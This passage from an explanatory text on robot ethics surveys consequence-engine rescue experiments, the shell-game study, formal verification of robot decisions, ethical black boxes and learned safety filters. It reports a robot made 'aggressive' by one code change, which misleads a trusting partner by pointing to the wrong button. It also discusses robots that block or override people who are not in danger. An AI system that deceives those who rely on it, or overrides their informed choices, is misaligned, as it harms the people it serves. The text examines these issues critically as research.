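Adding 2 to the first line would solve this. With "times", the lowest score for any action that keeps her safe would be 1.33, and the highest for any action that leaves her in danger would still be 0.75. The earlier version's simpler formula also avoided the problem, because it counted only the person's safety once she had given an order or was in danger. Under that formula, blocking in the fourth experiment would have scored nearly 1.00 against 0.08. In the second experiment every action would have scored the same, because the proxy was safe whatever the rescuer did, so the ethical layer left the order in force.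 *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) describes a later version of the system that compares the actions directly with one another under Asimov's laws.

The simpler formula also produced unexpected behaviour when Vanderelst and Winfield added a second proxy, without changing the software, and sent the two proxies to separate dangerous tables. The robot went to the slower proxy, which was further from harm. A sensible rescuer would have gone first to the one in more immediate danger and then tried to reach the other.

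The engine added up the two proxies' safety scores and chose the single action with the highest total. A slow walker can be stopped further from its table, which gives it a slightly higher score than a fast one stopped near the edge of danger. The total did not reflect that the slow walker could wait, or that the rescuer might have time for a second rescue. In ten further trials, the experimenters set both proxies to the same speed, but small random differences still made one slower, and the rescuer went to that one. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this behaviour and said it could be regarded as unethical. They left the test out of the journal version.

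### What the walker wants

Unlike the e-puck, the NAO rescuer guessed where the person wanted to go, but it used the guess only to predict where she would end up. The formula assigned no value to her reaching her goal.

Her wishes could affect the score only through O, and only if she gave the robot an order. The rescuer listened for just two sentences, "Go to location A" and "Go to location B", at the start of each trial. She could not tell it to leave her alone, or that she knew about the danger and was going anyway. If she had used one of those orders to send the robot out of her way, the formula would have dropped the order from the score of any action predicted to leave her within 36 cm of the hazard, as the fourth experiment shows. The cut-off depends only on distance, so it is the same for a woman who has thought through the risk and one who is confused.

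After each rescue, the robot went back to its errand. Vanderelst and Winfield count the danger as over once the proxy has stopped, which is reasonable because the proxy is itself a robot with no reason to be at the table. A person who wanted something from the table would set off again as soon as the way was clear, and the robot would come back to stop her. She would be most likely to reach the table if she waited until the robot was too far away to catch her.

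The earlier version of the paper also describes an "interpretation module" that would explain the robot's decisions to an untrained user. It might tell her, for example, that the robot had stopped her from entering a room because it had classified the room as dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build this module for the experiments. It would have been an improvement, since she could have judged the robot's reason, but she would still have had no way to reply.

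Vanderelst and Winfield did discuss a case in which the person's refusal matters. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics, had proposed rules for a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision if the harm of missing the dose and the benefit of taking it are both below a set threshold. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a consequence engine could follow this rule. It would predict the harm and benefit using figures from a health worker or a database, and keep reminding her as long as either was above the threshold.

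As in the NAO formula, her refusal counts only while the stakes are low. Above that threshold, the medicine robot keeps reminding her and she can keep refusing, whereas the NAO stands in front of her.

### The shell game

In their next experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield gave the robot a gentler option. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an imaginary shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. The player has a robot assistant, Walter, that can see through the cups. Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one.

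Their laboratory version used two NAOs and two large buttons on the floor, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The experimenters told only the helper which button was correct, so the proxy's choice was in effect random. This time the helper guessed the proxy's target from its direction of movement, not its gaze. It then simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button.

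For the pointing actions, the engine assumed the proxy would believe the helper and walk to whichever button the helper pointed at. The experimenters had programmed the proxy to do this.

The helper used the safety curve from the rescue experiments, with d now the distance from the wrong button. It considered only the proxy's score and acted if the scores for the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. The helper did nothing when the proxy headed for the correct button, but when the proxy headed for the wrong button, the helper raised an arm to point at the correct one, and the proxy changed course.

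### Why the helper pointed

To an older person, the difference between pointing and blocking matters a great deal. When a robot points, she learns what it knows and can still decide for herself. The helper chose pointing only because it scored about 0.08 higher, based on where the proxy would end up. If the proxy was heading for the wrong button, pointing would send it to the correct one, for a score of nearly 1.00 if the buttons were at least a metre apart. If the helper walked to the wrong button first, the proxy would stop half a metre from it, for a score of 0.92.

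That narrow lead depended on the proxy always doing what the helper suggested. Suppose a person followed the robot's advice only some of the time, with probability p, and otherwise carried on to the wrong button. Pointing would then have an expected score of

p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 0.08

This is higher than 0.92 only if p is above roughly 0.92. So if she ignored the robot more than about one time in twelve, the scoring would favour blocking her. The robot would treat a person who often made up her own mind more forcefully, unless the designers added a penalty for blocking, which neither the rescue formula nor the shell-game formula has.

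Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a robot can change what another robot does without getting in its way, as long as the second robot always follows its advice. They did not run a trial in which the proxy ignored the helper, so their experiments do not show how a robot should respond to a person who sees it pointing and carries on.

### The changed line

The shell-game experiments mainly tested how much of the helper's code would have to change to make it harmful. Only one line had to change, the one that combined the two robots' scores into a single value. The predictions and the list of actions stayed the same.

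| Version | Value it maximised | Proxy heading for the correct button | Proxy heading for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Proxy's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the proxy switches |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the correct button, blocking the proxy | Walks to the correct button and ignores the proxy |
| Aggressive | Minus the proxy's score | Points to the wrong button, and the proxy switches | Does nothing |

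Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each of the six cases. The competitive robot never tried to hurt the proxy, which was just in its way when both wanted the same button. The aggressive robot gained nothing for itself. It used the proxy's trust in its advice to make the proxy lose, and did nothing when the proxy was already losing.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since a robot needs the same abilities to help someone as to harm her. They are right, and the more information a robot has about a person, the better it can do either. A care robot that has learned which suggestions a person usually follows would be better able to mislead her.

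The experiment also assumes that the player wants to win. That was a safe assumption for the proxy, but a grandmother playing with her grandchild might want to lose. A helper that pointed out the right cup every time would then be working against her, even though its code was unaltered and nobody meant any harm. Whether the ethical version is helping depends on what she is trying to do, which the programmers decided in advance.

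### Winfield changes his mind

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), the first version of this work, Vanderelst and Winfield support building ethical robots but conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent their misuse, and they call for governance backed by legislation. In a 2016 Robohub article with the same title, Winfield was confident that the benefits far outweighed the risks. He suggested that a secure server could check a robot's ethical rules and issue a cryptographic ticket, without which the ethics functions would not run.

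By 2018 he was much less sure. The conference paper Vanderelst and Winfield presented that year sets out three risks. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or technician might change the robot's ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose, so that it behaved unethically. Hackers might gain access to the rules and turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. Encryption and authentication would help but would probably not stop a determined attacker.

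They concluded that, even with strong governance, these risks cast serious doubt on whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. Winfield acknowledged that he had changed his mind in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018).

Their argument about hacking depends on the claim that explicit ethics make a robot easier to turn into a weapon, because they concentrate its behaviour in a few rules. But the e-puck in the corridor had no ethical rules about people, only a large penalty for coming within 22 cm of another robot. Changing the sign of that penalty would make it seek out other robots. An attacker needs a robot that predicts where people will be and a number that determines how it responds to them, and any robot that plans its way around people has both. Concentrating the rules in one place also makes them easier to inspect, which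 was one reason for having a separate ethical layer.

A care robot without explicit ethical rules will still either block someone walking toward the stairs or let her pass. Its collision settings or its current task will determine which.

Authentication creates another problem in a home. A robot that failed the check would shut down in the 2016 version and keep running without its ethical functions in the 2018 version. If the internet connection went down, for example, someone who relied on the robot to warn her about hazards might not know that it had stopped doing so. The server could also confirm only that nobody had altered the rules, not that they suited her.

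### Who sets the line in a care home

Vanderelst and Winfield's advice on settings affects older people most directly. To guard against tampering, they recommend hard-coding a robot's ethics so that neither users nor support engineers can change them. In a care home, the manufacturer would then decide how close each resident may come to a hazard before the robot steps in, even for residents who were perfectly able to decide for themselves.

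In the NAO experiments that distance was 36 cm, based on two numbers the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Hard-coding such numbers would protect them from tampering, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting them. It also conflicts with the earlier version of the rescue paper, in which Vanderelst and Winfield favor a separate ethical layer partly because different users might want different settings.

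The three risks also leave out a more ordinary kind of change. Suppose a care-home manager, worried about being blamed for an accident, has the 0.25 in the safety curve raised to 1. The cut-off grows from 36 cm to 1.11 metres, and the robot starts blocking residents who come that close to a kettle or an outside door. Nobody has hacked the robot or changed the line that combines the scores. It still maximises the resident's predicted safety, so it is still the ethical version by the definition in the shell-game experiments. A check for altered signs would not detect the change, though residents would have much less freedom.

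The best argument for a fixed setting in a care home is that it would prevent that change. Staff and relatives might also want to adjust the robot, and may be in a better position to do so than residents. But locking everyone out treats the resident like the manager, even though she would be deciding about her own risk. The robot could instead let her reduce its interventions, prevent other people from increasing them, and record every change. It would still need some way to check whether a resident who reduced its interventions had understood the decision.

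In an invitation to a survey about care robots, Vanderelst and Willems wrote that if respondents largely agreed on a set of rules, it might be possible to design a robot with agreed ethics. If their answers varied widely, robots might need "substantial tuning by the user" before deployment. That would give the user the access that the 2018 paper recommends removing.

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Misselhorn goes further. She proposes that a domestic care system should act as its user's "moral avatar", a flexible extension of that person's own moral character. Designers would provide a basic framework of values, and the system would learn how to apply it for that user. She has in mind people living at home, where a system might look after just one person. She suggests that if a system were responsible for several people, that might be a reason to give each of them their own.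 A shared robot in a care home would need a separate profile for every resident, and it would have to recognise who was walking toward the stairs before deciding whether to step in.

It also matters who supplies the numbers. Misselhorn describes Jeremy, an early program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built to give utilitarian advice. It asks the user to rate how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and how likely that result is. A woman who loved her garden could rate a walk down its uneven steps at 2 and put the chance of a fall at the lowest setting, 0.2. She might be too optimistic, but the calculation would at least include what the walk meant to her.

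Another design, Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, would use medical history and measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It could detect the early signs of a heart attack, which Jeremy could not. But her pulse would rise on the steps whether she was frightened or enjoying herself. The NAO rescuer had less information than either system, since it predicted only how far she would end up from the hazard.

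## Writing the rules in logic and proving what the robot will choose

The NAO rescuer did what its designers intended in every trial, yet its formula could let an irrelevant order outweigh a rescue. The fault appears only when someone works through a case the trials left out, in which the robot has to stand close to the hazard. More trials might have found it, but trials cover only the situations someone thinks to test. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, took a different approach with Winfield, writing a robot's rules in logic and having a computer go through every situation the rules could apply to.

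### Checking every run

Computer scientists call this model checking. It needs a version of the system that a computer can run and a statement in formal logic about what should happen, such as "the robot never drives into the hole". Wherever events could go more than one way, the model checker tries one possibility and continues. When that run ends or reaches a situation already examined, the checker goes back to the last open choice and tries another. If the statement is false in any run, the checker reports that run as a counterexample. If it finds no counterexample after trying every possibility, the statement is true of the model.

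If two people each either take a step or stay put at three successive moments, they make six choices in total. They can therefore behave in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the checker tries them all. With ten people, there would be over a billion. This growth is the method's main weakness. The model must also have a finite number of situations, whereas a robot in a physical arena can be in infinitely many positions.

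A proof about a model is no use if the model misdescribes the system. Java Pathfinder, a checker for Java programs, avoids this problem by running the program itself along every possible path. Dennis and Fisher helped adapt it for agents, which are programs built from stored beliefs, goals and rules. A belief here is a statement in the program's memory, such as "danger is close", and it may be false.

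### The hole scene on a grid

To apply this to the consequence engine, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the engine in Java and shrank the arena to a 5-by-5 grid (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015). They built the prototype in less than a week.

The hole is the central square. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side, with the hole between the robot and its destination. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square. Each human has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

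The engine first simulates each candidate action and lists who would fall or collide. It then filters the actions using a list that ranks human safety above the robot's. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, and from those, only the ones with the lowest harm to the robot. Another part of the program picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its destination.

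Filtering twice corrects a fault in the original if-then rule, which could let the robot drive into the hole when the robot was the only danger to the person. The filter for humans removes the action that would hit her, and the filter for the robot then removes the one that ends in the hole. The second pass was added late as a repair. The 30 September entry in the team's open lab notebook, the Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), describes fixing the engine so that it looked for the best action for everybody, even when some had priority.

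### The human behind the hole

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its destination, but it could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes one does. The robot cannot tell that a human is in danger until that human has moved, and by then the robot has made its first move. That move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its destination in one step. From there, the hole could lie between the robot and human 2, so the robot could not reach human 2 in a straight line without falling in.

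Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker statement, that a human never falls if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. This held for both humans, even though the robot can reach only one of them when both are in danger. In those cases the hole always cut off the path to human 2, so the statement didn't require the robot to save human 2. The team recognised this as an accident of the layout. The result would have been different if the robot had chosen its first move at random among equally good squares.

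To find out how often human 2 fell, the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell. For human 2, PRISM returned 0.71875, or 23/32. Dennis and colleagues report this as the probability that human 2 falls, but the query in the notebook was for the probability that human 2 *never* falls. On that reading, human 2 falls with probability 9/32, or about 28%. The published figure matches the notebook's final output exactly, so the paper most likely mislabels it.

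The grid results are far from the e-puck results. In the 33 e-puck trials with two proxy humans, at least one proxy stayed out of the hole in 58% of runs and both did in 9%. On the grid, at least one human always stays out, and both do in 72% of runs by the notebook's query or 28% by the paper's wording. Dennis and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the crude grid. A robot that can cross the whole arena in one step cannot fail by dithering on the way, as the e-puck did. The humans on the grid also moved at random, while the proxies drove steadily toward the hole, and small differences in when and in what direction the proxies set off decided which one the robot went to. PRISM's probabilities are exact only for the grid.

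PRISM was still useful for finding mistakes. At first, the engine scored each action by the worst harm to any one human, so if human 2 was going to fall whatever the robot did, saving human 1 made no difference to the score. In that version, PRISM calculated a 12.5% chance that human 1 would fall and a 6.25% chance that both humans would. Dennis then changed the engine to add up the harm to all humans. With the harm scores from the original hole scene, letting both fall would score 20, while bumping into one and letting the other fall would score 14. In the next set of results, human 1 never fell.

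Adding has a drawback too. With the same scores, bumping into three people on the way to saving a fourth from a fall would total 12 and letting her fall would total 10, so the engine would let her fall. That fits the team's stated aim of minimising the number of people harmed, but few people would want a robot to behave that way.

### The engine on its own

The grid results depend on where the hole is and how the humans move, so Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides, the robot collides. Each action has 16 possible combinations, so four actions have 65,536, and the checker covered them all.

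It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each alternative would put a human in the hole, put the robot in the hole or cause a human to collide with something. According to the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook, one of these checks took almost two hours.

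These results hold for any room and any pattern of walking, as long as the predictions use the same four outcomes. But they apply to the Java engine, not to the Python program that steered the e-pucks, which used potential functions instead of a filter. Dennis and colleagues needed the rewrite because the original program's ethical reasoning was too closely tied to the rest of the robot's code to check separately.

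### Four modules

The next project linked the proof more closely to the robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) describe what they call the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. It ran on the same NAO humanoids as the earlier rescue experiments. The team wrote the decision rules in a restricted style of Python that their software could translate automatically for the model checker.

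Many robot controllers work in layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge and opening the door, and the bottom layer turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical layer between the middle and bottom layers, so it could check each task before the robot started it.

The ethical layer has four modules. A simulation module predicts the result of every task the controller proposes, and a decision module checks whether any of them keeps the person far enough from danger. If none does, a planner module generates three more candidate actions: moving to the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, or to either of two evenly spaced points further along. The simulation module tests these too, and the decision module chooses from the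 whole list. A recorder logs what the other modules did.

In the e-puck experiments, the main controller had to generate every square of the grid as a possible destination, which worked only because the arena was tiny. The planner leaves the controller unchanged and adds options only when a person seems to be in danger. However, Bremner and colleagues designed it for this one experiment and acknowledge that it probably doesn't find the best interception points even there. It also generates only interceptions, so the robot cannot choose to call out a warning.

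### Five measures and an order of priority

The simulation module calculates five numbers for each candidate action: the person's final distance from danger, the robot's final distance from danger, the robot's final distance from its objective, how long the robot would wait at the interception point before the person arrived, and how far it would have to walk.

The earlier NAO rescuer merged its measures into a single desirability score. Bremner and colleagues kept them separate because a merged score makes it hard for people to see why a robot chose an action, and because a model checker can only check a finite number of situations, which a formula that can produce any number does not provide.

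The decision module compares candidate actions two at a time, applying a list of rules in order. It moves on to the next rule only if the current one does not favor either action.

| Order | Rule | What the module compares |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | Keep the person from harm | Person's distance from danger |
| Law 2 | Obey orders | Robot's distance from where it was told to go |
| Law 3 | Protect itself | Robot's distance from danger |
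| 4a | If the person is far from danger, allow time to spare | Robot's waiting time at the interception point |
| 4b | If the person is close to danger, keep the walk short | Robot's walking distance |

The team added the last two rules to Asimov's laws. Arriving early lets the robot block the person even if its prediction was slightly wrong, and walking less makes it less likely to fall.

Each of the three laws has a threshold. If two actions both leave the person more than 1.5 metres from the danger, they count as equal under the first law, even if one leaves her much further away. An action that meets the threshold ranks above one that doesn't. If neither meets it, the one that leaves her further from the danger ranks higher.

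This prevents the fault in the single-score formula, because an order now matters only between actions that the first law has already judged equal.

A fixed threshold also keeps the comparisons consistent. Suppose the module instead ignored any difference of less than 20 cm, and three actions left the person 100, 115 and 130 cm from danger. The first and second would count as equally safe, as would the second and third, but the third would be safer than the first. If the first action followed an order best and the third worst, the first would beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first, so the robot would have no best action. In the supplement to their paper, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that their thresholds cannot produce such a circle. The proof assumes that no two actions ever have exactly the same distance or time. If two actions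 tied on every rule, the module would select neither.

A strict order also rules out compromise. If two actions are predicted to leave a woman 1.40 and 1.41 metres from a hazard, the robot has to take the second, even if that means disobeying her and destroying itself. The old formula would have treated the one-centimetre difference as negligible. Dennis and colleagues had already noted this limitation in their 2015 engine, which could not express that a very bad outcome for the robot might matter more than a minor one for a person. Their example was a robot that comes "too close" to somebody to avoid being destroyed.

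The thresholds are also ethical choices. Bremner and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. They argue that people can see what each threshold does because it has a clear label and a single use, unlike the constants in the old formula. The distance of 1.5 metres allowed for errors in the simulation. In the earlier experiments, the person counted as in danger within 36 cm of the hazard, so the new robot would step in about four times as far from it. In a small kitchen, almost all of the floor is within 1.5 metres of the cooker.

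### Five trials

The arena had the same dimensions as before, with object A designated dangerous and object B safe. The proxy human walked at about 2 cm per second and the rescuer at about 4. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. The work dates to December 2017, according to the dataset, Bremner (2019), in *Verifiable autonomy*.

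| Experiment | Proxy human | Rescuer's objective | What the rescuer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own goal | Went to B |
| 2. Obedience | Stood still | A, on the proxy's order | Went to A and stopped half a metre away |
| 3. Rescue | Walked toward A | B, its own goal | Blocked the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Rescue before obeying | Walked toward A | A, on the proxy's order | Blocked the proxy, then went to A |
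| 5. Rescue with the added rules | Walked toward A | B, its own goal | Blocked the proxy closer to A, then went to B |

In the third experiment, the simulation predicted walking times inaccurately, so the rescuer met the proxy from the side instead of standing in its path. The rescuer still reached the proxy because it updated its plan about once a second.

The team first switched on rules 4a and 4b in the fifth experiment, for which it also lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The rescuer now chose the second interception point over the first, because it would have longer to wait there. It met the proxy directly on its path, as rule 4a was meant to ensure, but the proxy got much closer to the danger first. The rule makes the robot more likely to be in place in time, but leaves less room for error if it isn't.

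In the five trials, the proxy never walked toward the safe object or turned away from the dangerous one on its own. Like the earlier experiments, these trials therefore did not measure how often the robot would block someone who was in no danger.

### A flight recorder for decisions

The recorder logs the robot's stored beliefs in every cycle, along with the candidate actions, their scores, the rule the decision module used and the result of each comparison. Every entry has a time stamp. Bremner and colleagues reconstructed the robot's reasoning in each experiment from these logs. For the first plan in the third experiment, the reasoning went like this:

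| Candidate action | Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to A | Too close | Not needed | Rejected |
| Walk to B | Too close | Not needed | Rejected |
| Earliest interception point | Far enough | Too close, but further than at the middle point | Selected |
| Middle interception point | Far enough | Too close | Rejected |
| Last interception point | Too close | Not needed | Rejected |

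The proxy was walking toward A, so the robot inferred that A was the proxy's goal and that the proxy was in danger. Nobody had given the robot an order, so the second law did not apply.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry such a recorder, modelled on the flight data recorders in aircraft. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. Bremner and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to read the data. Makers of partly self-driving cars had fitted recorders but let only their own experts see the contents.

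*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* turns the proposal into a draft open standard for recording sensor readings, movements and control decisions. Researchers have tried out the idea on staged accidents. RoboTIPS, a research project on responsible robotics, staged one in Bristol in July 2022 with five volunteers and a Pepper humanoid playing a care robot. Two investigators examined the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the robot's logs and correctly identified the robot's role in the accident. Winfield (2025) describes a similar exercise with an exoskeleton, a wearable powered frame.

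The draft standard is written for investigating accidents and near misses. A robot that every afternoon stops a resident from going out to her garden causes neither. Its logs would record each intervention, but somebody would have to decide that they were worth looking at. The logs would also leave out whether she knew about the steps, because the simulation assumes that the person never knows which places are dangerous.

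### Proving the laws

Bremner and colleagues then checked the decision module in much the same way as the 2015 team had checked its engine. They replaced the simulator with a program that could return any result for each comparison. For each pair of actions and each law, the first action could be better, the second could be better, or they could be equal. The model checker went through the combinations and tested three statements, one for each of Asimov's laws:

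- If the robot chooses an action that puts the person in significant danger, the alternative would put her in greater danger.
- If it chooses an action that takes it further from where she told it to go, the alternative would put her in more danger.
- If it chooses an action that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative would put her in more danger or take the robot further from where she told it to go.

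All three held. The checks ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and the time they took depended heavily on the number of candidate actions.

| | Two candidate actions | Three candidate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Law 2 | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Law 3 | 52 seconds | 76 hours |
| Situations examined | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

Each check for three actions finished in about three days once the team excluded circular results from the stand-in program. In the first attempt, the program could rate the first action safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first, and the team stopped that attempt after a week. Another check confirmed that the robot would always choose an action, which is false if circular results are allowed.

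The exclusion is safe if the real comparisons never form a cycle, which the supplement's informal proof was meant to establish. Bremner and colleagues also suggest a monitor that would detect broken assumptions while the robot is running, so that the robot could react to conditions the proof did not cover.

The proof also covers fewer actions than the trials used. Bremner and colleagues treat three candidate actions as enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the module chose among five, the planner's three plus the two objects. Checking five by computer would be hard because the number of cases grows so quickly. Two actions make one pair, which by the paper's description can have 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 sets of results. Three actions make three pairs, with 108³, or about 1.3 million, and five make ten pairs, with about 2 × 10²⁰. Since the module always compares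 two actions at a time, a short argument on paper would probably extend the result to five, but the computer did not check that case.

The model checker ran a Java translation of the Python rules, not the robot's own code, and treated the surrounding Python as a black box. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works directly on Python.

### Right for the right reasons

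Bremner and colleagues say they can prove that the robot chooses for the reasons its designers intended, which are its stored beliefs and the results of its comparisons. They cannot guarantee good results in an unpredictable world. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman is about to walk into the stove and the robot blocks her, the robot has still made the choice that the proof guarantees.

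A proof also covers only the exact formula that the checker tested, and people can misread formulas, as seems to have happened with the 0.71875 in the 2015 paper. In the 2019 manuscript, two of the three formulas don't match the descriptions beside them. As printed, the formula for the first law would forbid the robot from ever choosing the action that was safer for the person. The robot would have failed that test immediately, so the mismatches are presumably misprints, but readers would need to check the archived code to confirm what the team proved.

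Looking only one action ahead causes problems even when the prediction is correct. Dennis and colleagues note that their engine cannot detect when an action will lead to a situation where every option is bad. This happened in their grid, where the engine allowed the robot to move to the far corner because the move harmed nobody, but it left the robot on the wrong side of the hole from human 2.

They also list two limits on the rules. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which they expect to be too simple for robots in the home, where a person's privacy may conflict with a duty to report something. The engine also cannot work out from first principles what ought to matter, so somebody else has to supply the priorities. Later research has made some progress on the first limit. Using the same checking tools, researchers have built an agent that changes its ethical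 rules according to context, and have checked that every context preserves the values most important to the user. The tools remained in use, and *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) documents a version from that year.

*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), by master's students at the University of Bergen, included a test for false alarms. The students put a robot and a human on a simulated 15 by 15 grid with patches of lava. The human took the shortest route to a goal that the robot did not know. The robot judged danger from the direction the human was facing and the human's distance from the lava, and stepped in the way when the human came too close. It could save the human from the lava. But when the students left only two lava squares and moved the goal so that the human's route never touched them, the robot still tried to stop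 the human.

Alvarez and colleagues point out that the robot had not broken the First Law, because the law does not count lost freedom as harm. A model checker testing for that law would have found no violation. Changing the distance at which the robot reacts would only replace one error with another, because a robot that reacts later may miss a rescue and one that reacts earlier gets in the way more often.

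Adding the second law, which the students left out, would not have helped either, because an order to stop the rescue would still rank below the first law. They argue that a robot could obey all three laws by never letting its owner leave the house, or by frightening her into staying in. They suggest widening "harm" to include lost autonomy, but people may disagree about whether an action is help or interference. Each user would then have to define part of the law for herself, and the laws would lose the simplicity that makes them attractive and easy to check.

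## Robots that predict harm with learned world models

The proofs in the last section covered what a robot chooses once its simulator has predicted the outcomes, but not the simulator itself, which was hand-written for a flat arena with hazards at known positions. A kitchen is harder to simulate this way. No simple formula gives the moment when a bag of sweets, held by the wrong end, will spill onto the table. Some roboticists therefore have a program learn the simulation, called a world model, from recordings, usually video paired with the robot's own movements. A world model can support a safety filter, which checks a proposed action just before the robot executes it and replaces it if the predicted result is unsafe.

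### An open bag of Skittles

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any on the table. Once a camera can see candy falling, it is too late to prevent the spill, so the filter has to detect the earlier moment when a spill becomes unavoidable. If the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upward, for example, a spill is already unavoidable even if nothing has come out yet.

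The team recorded 1,300 short episodes. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator picked up the bag cleanly, and in 150 the operator spilled candy. They marked the images that showed a spill by hand and trained the filter on this material. On the real arm, the filter repeats four steps 15 times a second:

1. An encoder turns the pictures from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the arm's wrist, into a long list of numbers called the latent state.
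2. Whoever or whatever is controlling the arm proposes a movement, and the world model predicts the latent state one step later.
3. A value function gives the predicted state a score, V, which estimates whether the arm could still avoid a spill from there.
4. If V is above 0.3, the arm makes the proposed movement. Otherwise the filter substitutes a movement from a safety policy, a second program trained to keep V as high as possible.

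The value function rests on one equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z is the current state, z′ is the state that would follow a particular movement, and the maximum is over every movement the arm could make. The score ℓ(z) comes from a classifier trained on the marked images, and is positive if there is no spill and negative if there is.

Suppose ℓ is 0.8 now, a gentle lift leads to a state with a value of 0.6, and a yank leads to one with a value of −0.5. V is 0.6 because the arm can still choose the gentle lift. Just after a yank, the picture may look fine and ℓ may be 0.7, but if every movement now leads to −0.5 or worse, V is at most −0.5, which means the spill is unavoidable even though it isn't visible yet.

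The equation defines each state's V in terms of the next state's V, so computing it takes an enormous number of simulated movements. Nakamura and colleagues did this in advance, by trial and error inside the world model, without spilling any more real candy. They also gave slightly less weight to states further in the future so that the learning would settle on one answer.

The e-puck's consequence engine simulated thirty actions for 10 seconds each, while the filter simulates one action for a fifteenth of a second and uses the value function to evaluate everything afterwards. The value function is calculated on the assumption that the arm will make the best available movement at every later step, so it allows for plans such as "go forward, then swerve", which the corridor robot could not test. But the filter produces only a single number, whereas the NAO's recorder could list a predicted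 outcome for each candidate action.

### How often it prevented the failure

Nobody can calculate the exact V for a bag of candy, so Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. They tested 250 starting positions from which the exact solution could avoid the obstacle. The filter, working from images, avoided it from 240 of them, and a version that received the car's true position avoided it from 246. When the team removed all right turns from the training data, the filter classified positions as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

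That gap made the filter too cautious. A gap in the examples of failure would make it not cautious enough, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with an unfiltered controller and with an earlier type of filter that estimates the risk of failure. They ran each version 50 times.

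| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk filter's limit made the arm give up on most attempts and prevented only three more accidents. With the latent safety filter, the arm gave up less often and had fewer accidents, but it still toppled a block in one run out of five.

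For the candy test, the team needed a controller that would spill reliably, so they trained one on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed and never spilled when lifted by the closed end. With an open bag, this controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing a single Skittle in three of them and about a quarter of the bag in the other. Fifteen runs is a small sample, so the true failure rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter doesn't interfere with good movements.

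The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter could likewise recognise every packet, jug and pan in a home, of which there are hundreds, and still mispredict how they will move.

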